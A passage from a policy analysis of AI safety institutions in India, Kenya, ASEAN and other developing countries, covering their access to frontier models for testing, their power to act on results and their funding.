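India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a hub in the IT ministry linked to universities and companies around the country. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026, and in July a minister told parliament that the institute "is being established" (*India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*, 2026). On 7 October, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still referred to its formal constitution as a future step (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). India's AI guidelines rely on the institute for technical work that it was not ready to do 21 months after the announcement.

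The Mission has instead funded 13 research projects, including work at IIT Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of harmful or incorrect data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The Atlantic Council considers this a distinctive contribution. But Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told a conference in New Delhi that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

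Indian officials have had some access to a frontier model through the country's cybersecurity agencies. Four government bodies could use Claude Mythos after Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, until the American order cut them off in June. On 13 July, almost two weeks after Washington lifted the order, India was still negotiating to regain access, according to Aryan's *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (2026). Meanwhile CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyberattacks, practised on models that the IT ministry's secretary estimated were 60% to 70% as capable as the best. By October CERT-In had access to Mythos again, for controlled tests with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

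This access is valuable, and few developing countries have anything like it. But CERT-In is using Mythos to look for flaws in software, not to decide whether the model itself is safe to release.

### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its title, like that of the Commons, no longer includes "safety". The new name describes its role quite well, because members develop shared methods for testing advanced AI and do not regulate anyone.

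Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in New Delhi that his country was the network's only member from the Global South. Singapore is also a member and belongs to the G77, so his claim holds only if "Global South" excludes Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income member. Its clearest contribution so far is to the 2025 language exercise, which included Kiswahili among its ten languages.

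Membership lets Kenya help design tests, but it does not give access to unreleased models, which developers grant through separate agreements with individual institutes, mainly the British and American ones. Thigo said that many of his colleagues who evaluate models do so from the outside, and that researchers also lack computing power and red-teaming experience. He suggested that the new Global South network run an annual red-teaming exercise and set up regional branches.

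### Three tests

To protect people from both severe risks and everyday failures, an institution needs a chance to examine models before release, some means of acting on the results, and funding that does not depend on a single source.

| Institution | Can it examine frontier models before release? | Can it act on what it finds? | Does it have more than one funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | No | Only by persuading companies and public buyers | Possibly; no public budget |
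| Trusted AI Commons | No, it collects tools | No | Several partners, no known budget |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Not so far | Only through its member governments | Unsettled; Malaysia hosts the secretariat |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Not yet operating | Sector regulators would have to act | No, the Indian government pays |
| Kenya's membership of the international network | No | Only through Kenya's own regulators and purchasing | Unclear |

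None of these institutions passes the first test, but even the British institute has no legal right to examine unreleased models and relies on agreements with developers. The second test distinguishes them better, because a government can ban a product or refuse to buy it, while a research network cannot. The third test is easiest for India, where funding from a single state budget is probably more secure than several short grants.

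### A seat without influence

Png's paradox of participation, in which the people already in charge keep the decisions, could apply to these bodies too. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at the meetings after the Geneva Dialogue complained that UN processes had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the people AI affects. They also called finance the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. Tech Policy Press reported that a Pakistani delegate said during the Dialogue that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Five new networks would not change that if they only collected examples for others to consider.

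Rudra Chaudhuri argues in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that India already has a voice in most of the forums where standards are taking shape, from Pax Silica to the UN Dialogue, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He expects the leading AI companies to agree on common standards and the established safety institutes to endorse them. Countries that cannot run the tests themselves will then have to accept the results. On this view, evaluation skills must come first, because delegates need measurements to dispute a standard rather than only ask for a fairer one.

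The reply is right about the order but goes too far if it implies that influence will follow. India's cyber agency had skilled staff in June and lost its access anyway. Skills also take years to build, and Ravindran warned at the New Delhi launch that networks starting at the same time in Africa, China and the UN could compete with each other. If each trains its own small team in the same methods, they will use up scarce specialists and money.

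Safety institutions in developing countries could sensibly start with work that needs nobody's permission, such as testing open-weight models in Hausa or Telugu. Many of these countries will use such models because they are cheap. The results would help ministries choose what to buy, and the testing would train people who could later examine closed models. These tests happen after release, too late to stop a dangerous model, so they do not replace access before release.

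Singapore has moved furthest from testing models towards having a say in the rules. In September 2026 it joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Singapore's wealth and diplomatic experience probably contributed as much to this as its safety institute did. If governments do negotiate a convention, poorer members could use it to ask for the right to have their own testers examine models before release, since training testers does not give them access to the models.
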